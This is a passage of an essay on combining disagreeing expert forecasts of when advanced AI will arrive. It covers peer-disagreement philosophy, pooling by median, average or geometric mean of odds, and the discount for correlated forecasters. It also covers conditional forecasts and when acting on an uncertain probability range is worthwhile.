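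Kelly agrees with Elga that someone who knows only what equally good judges think should give those judges equal weight. A reader who can't follow the argument over METR's report is close to this position. But most readers can check something, such as whether a forecaster has answered a critic's main point. On Kelly's view, they should use whatever they can check, even if it is only a small part of the evidence.

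Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, is more concerned with how people choose the weights. Under his principle of Independence, I shouldn't use the reasoning behind my own opinion on a question to judge how much weight someone else's opinion on it deserves. Suppose two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. The first shouldn't conclude that her friend made a mistake just because she got $43 herself. Similarly, a reader shouldn't dismiss Kokotajlo as a crank because he says 2027, or LeCun as out of touch because he doubts LLMs. The reader can still weigh their opinions by their expertise, past forecasts and interests.

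When people have had a lot of practice with a kind of question, an answer that strikes them as absurd is usually wrong. In Elga's example, two friends work out each person's share of the bill for a modest dinner. One gets $28 and the other $280, and Elga thinks the first can reasonably trust her own answer. Hardly anyone has had similar practice with AI. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching Olympiad gold by 2025 must have found the idea close to absurd. So a reader's feeling that "superintelligence by 2028" is crazy shouldn't count for much, and neither should an enthusiast's feeling that "not before 2060" is.

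Christensen also considers a third party who hears two people disagree. If she is as good a judge as they are, she should use the evidence as well as their opinions, so in Kelly's example she should end up somewhere below 50 percent. But if they are far more expert than she is, it may be better for her to rely only on their opinions. Most of us are probably in that position on the technical parts of a timeline.

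### Three ways to pool probabilities

Suppose three forecasters estimate, on the same day, the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive by the end of 2030. The first says 20 percent, the second 50 percent and the third 2 percent. Real forecasters rarely answer the same question on the same day.

One can take the median, which is the middle forecast, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even. One can average the probabilities. Or one can take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

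odds = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

For the first two forecasters, the odds are 0.25 and 1. The square root of their product is 0.5, which is a probability of 33 percent. The third forecaster's odds are about 0.0204. The cube root of the product of all three odds is about 0.172, which is a probability of about 15 percent.

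| Forecasts | Median | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50% | 35% | 35% | 33% |
| 20%, 50%, 2% | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| 20%, 50%, 0.2% | 20% | 23% | 7% |
| 20%, 50%, 98% | 50% | 56% | 70% |

The methods give nearly the same result in the first row but differ more when one forecast is extreme. Lowering one forecast from 2 percent to 0.2 percent barely changes the average because the difference is less than two percentage points. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so cutting one forecaster's odds tenfold cuts the pooled odds by more than half. A forecast near 100 percent has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. A forecast of exactly zero makes the pooled forecast zero, so if one read Prescod-Weinstein's statement that there is "no risk" as 0 percent, the result would be zero no matter how many other people gave higher forecasts.

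That sensitivity is useful if the third forecaster has a good reason for his extreme forecast. If he knows that a fire has just destroyed the main chip factory, the difference between 2 and 0.2 percent is informative, but if he is merely overconfident, it is noise. The median ignores how far his forecast is from the others, which protects against overconfidence but also loses information such as news of the fire.

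Tests on real forecasts mildly favor the geometric mean. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared methods on 69 geopolitical questions that about 1,300 people had answered, and the geometric mean beat the average and the median. It beat them again on roughly 850 resolved Metaculus questions when recent forecasts counted for more, with a Brier score of 0.116 against 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the average. Weighting all forecasts equally worsened its score to 0.130, so the choice of weights mattered more than the choice of method. In an older experiment by David Seaver, in which small groups answered trivia questions, the average and the geometric mean did about equally well. These results are only weak evidence about questions that take decades to resolve.

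Satopää's team did better still by "extremizing", which means raising the pooled odds to a power that moves the result away from 50 percent. Christensen gives an example that shows why this can work. Someone is 92 percent confident after allowing for her own mistakes, then learns that an equally reliable friend is 91 percent confident. She should become more confident than either of them was, because the friend has in effect checked her work. No kind of averaging can give that answer. But the friend must have checked it independently, and AI forecasters read one another constantly. Extremizing can also change a forecast drastically. A power of 2.5 would turn the 33 percent in the first row into 15 percent, and that power brought no clear gain on the Metaculus questions.

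The geometric mean also has a theoretical advantage. If forecasters agree on how strong a piece of new evidence is, it gives the same result whether they update before or after pooling. Suppose the first two forecasters learn something that both think is three times as likely if TED-AI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. Their odds rise to 0.75 and 3, and the pooled probability is 60 percent. Pooling first and then tripling the pooled odds also gives 60 percent. Averaging the probabilities gives 59 percent if they update first and 62 percent if they pool first.

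*Average probabilities, not log odds* takes the opposite side. (Averaging log odds, the logarithms of the odds, is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.) The paper considers a case where one expert says 10 percent, another says 1 percent, and you know nothing about the subject or about which of them to trust. If you think exactly one of them has the right number, and each is equally likely to be that one, the rules of probability give half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5 percent. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 3.2 percent.

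Much of the timeline dispute seems to be about whether AI that is good at research will soon become good at everything else or will need years of data from each field. Forecasters' numbers mostly follow from which of these they believe. A reader who can't tell which is true should probably use the arithmetic mean of the forecasts. If the forecasters instead have different pieces of evidence about the same process, the geometric mean is better. Real disagreements are a mixture of the two, so it makes sense to calculate both means. A large gap between them means that one forecaster is having a big effect on the result, and it is worth finding out why that forecaster is so sure.

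### Why heads can't simply be counted

All three methods treat each forecast as separate evidence, so they don't account for Goldman's warning about people who would have agreed anyway. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was a coincidence.

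Statistics offers a way to put a number on such shared influences. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always the same. If each error has variance s², the variance of the average error is:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent forecasters it would be s² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

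effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of r = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective number in a large group. If r were only 0.1 among the 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey, they would be equivalent to about ten independent forecasters.

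Nobody has measured r for AI timelines. That would take many resolved forecasts from the same people, and the long-range ones haven't resolved. So these figures only show how much correlation could matter. r seems likely to be high among the forecasters who moved to early dates in November 2026, because many of them know each other well and most were reacting to the same METR report. If METR overestimated how much AI had helped Anthropic, their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

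Skeptics deserve the same discount when they repeat one argument. If ten columnists doubt early superintelligence because Narayanan and Kapoor have said that organizations adapt slowly, their opinions add little evidence beyond Narayanan and Kapoor's own. The leading skeptics have more varied reasons, but a reader who only counts op-eds will miss that variety.

A rough way to avoid counting the same reasoning several times is to average the forecasts within each group first, then average the groups. Suppose five close colleagues all say 50 percent and one outsider says 5 percent. A plain average gives 42.5 percent, but averaging by group gives 27.5. If instead one person says 50 percent and five people repeat somebody's argument for 5 percent, the plain average is 12.5 percent and the grouped average is again 27.5. If the five did some work of their own, grouping gives them too little weight,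 and the best answer lies between the two averages.

The two sides can also err in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI's progress on the mathematics tests. Pooling their forecasts would still have produced an underestimate, because errors cancel out only when some forecasts are too high and others too low.

### When not to average

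In its review of expert forecasts, 80,000 Hours lists the year by which each of five groups gave AGI a 25 percent chance: 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, about 2029 for a team of AI-minded superforecasters called Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The average of these years, 2032, isn't a meaningful forecast because it mixes answers to different questions, given between 2022 and January 2025. The leaders had no clear definition of AGI, the researchers were asked about every task, and Metaculus required robotics. 80,000 Hours sensibly puts some weight on every group instead of averaging the years, and concludes only that experts think AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer.

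Forecasts of different milestones can still limit one another. Any superintelligence would also meet the standard for TED-AI, so superintelligence by 2030 can't be more likely than TED-AI by 2030. The probability of superintelligence by 2030 is the probability of TED-AI by 2030 multiplied by the chance that, if TED-AI arrives by then, superintelligence does too. If those two chances are 40 percent and 50 percent, superintelligence by 2030 has a 20 percent chance.

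Conditions need a similar conversion. Lifland and colleagues' 35 to 65 percent for TED-AI before 2028 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a reader takes the middle of that range, thinks a slowdown has a 30 percent chance, and would give TED-AI a 10 percent chance if one happened. The unconditional probability is then:

0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.38

Only the 38 percent should be pooled with forecasts that already allow for a slowdown. The 30 and 10 percent are invented, and a reader who expects governments to act soon would get a much lower total.

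Forecasts are hardest to combine when some were made before important news and others after it. Elga imagines a man who has secretly been seeding the clouds and hears a weather forecaster, who doesn't know this, give rain a 5 percent chance. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than accept her 5 percent or ignore her. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also lacked relevant information, because it gave its median date, 2050, months before METR's report on Anthropic. Readers need the panel's forecast in light of that report, but nobody has asked for it. The panel would not necessarily move as far as Lifland did, because the report changes little for people who doubt breadth. The best a reader can do is shift the panel's date somewhat earlier and widen the range around it.

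A person's later forecast normally replaces their earlier one. Averaging Kokotajlo's dates from August and November would count the evidence he already had in August twice and anything he learned since then only once.

Averaging median years is misleading even when the forecasts otherwise match. If one expert's median is 2028 and another's is 2060, the average is 2044, a year in which both may think superintelligence is unlikely to arrive. Pooling their probabilities for each year preserves both the early and the late possibility.

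### Acting on a range

Combining forecasts still leaves a range, but its width may not matter. Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L if TED-AI arrived by 2030. Judged by expected cost alone, the measure is worth taking if the probability of that arrival is higher than C/L. A government that could spend $1 billion on emergency planning to prevent $50 billion of damage should do it at any probability above 2 percent. Pooling the three invented forecasts gave between 15 and 24 percent, depending on the method, so the plan is worth funding whichever method is used. If the plan cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the choice of method could change the decision. It would then be better to look for more evidence or a cheaper plan.

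The main argument for preparing for early dates that probably won't come true is that a serious risk can call for action even when experts disagree about it. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an airplane that 30 percent of experts say will explode and 70 percent say won't. Nobody would treat that disagreement as a reason to do nothing. Karnofsky likewise saw no reason to wait for a consensus. Williams doubts the early dates but accepts much of this argument. He knows of no decisive argument against the proponents, so he thinks skeptics have to allow that the proponents may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

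The airplane comparison makes the choice look too easy, though. A passenger who takes another flight loses only an afternoon. Halting AI research for several years could delay new medicines, and a country that halted alone might fall behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the opposing case in a 2024 essay about the probability of human extinction from AI, rather than arrival dates. They argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have no similar past events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, which leaves only personal judgment. In their view, a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1 percent risk of something unprecedented from a 10 percent risk. They also argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number based on some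 experts' intuition doesn't meet that standard.

The first part of this applies less strongly to dates than to extinction, because forecasters can at least check their expectations about test scores and research speed every few months, and some have changed their dates as a result. It is still a fair warning against taking the difference between 15 and 24 percent very seriously. But governments can't avoid the question by refusing to use a number. A government that does nothing about early superintelligence is acting as if the chance were too low to justify any available measure, even the cheap ones.

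The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, because Narayanan and Kapoor favored policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better defenses against hacking, outside testing of new models, and protection for employees who report problems would all qualify, and they would also be useful if TED-AI arrived in 2028. The political argument is much stronger against a long pause in training, which would demand large sacrifices from people who think the early dates are fantasy. Supporters of a pause would do better to argue for it as Bengio does, with reasons that don't depend on a date.
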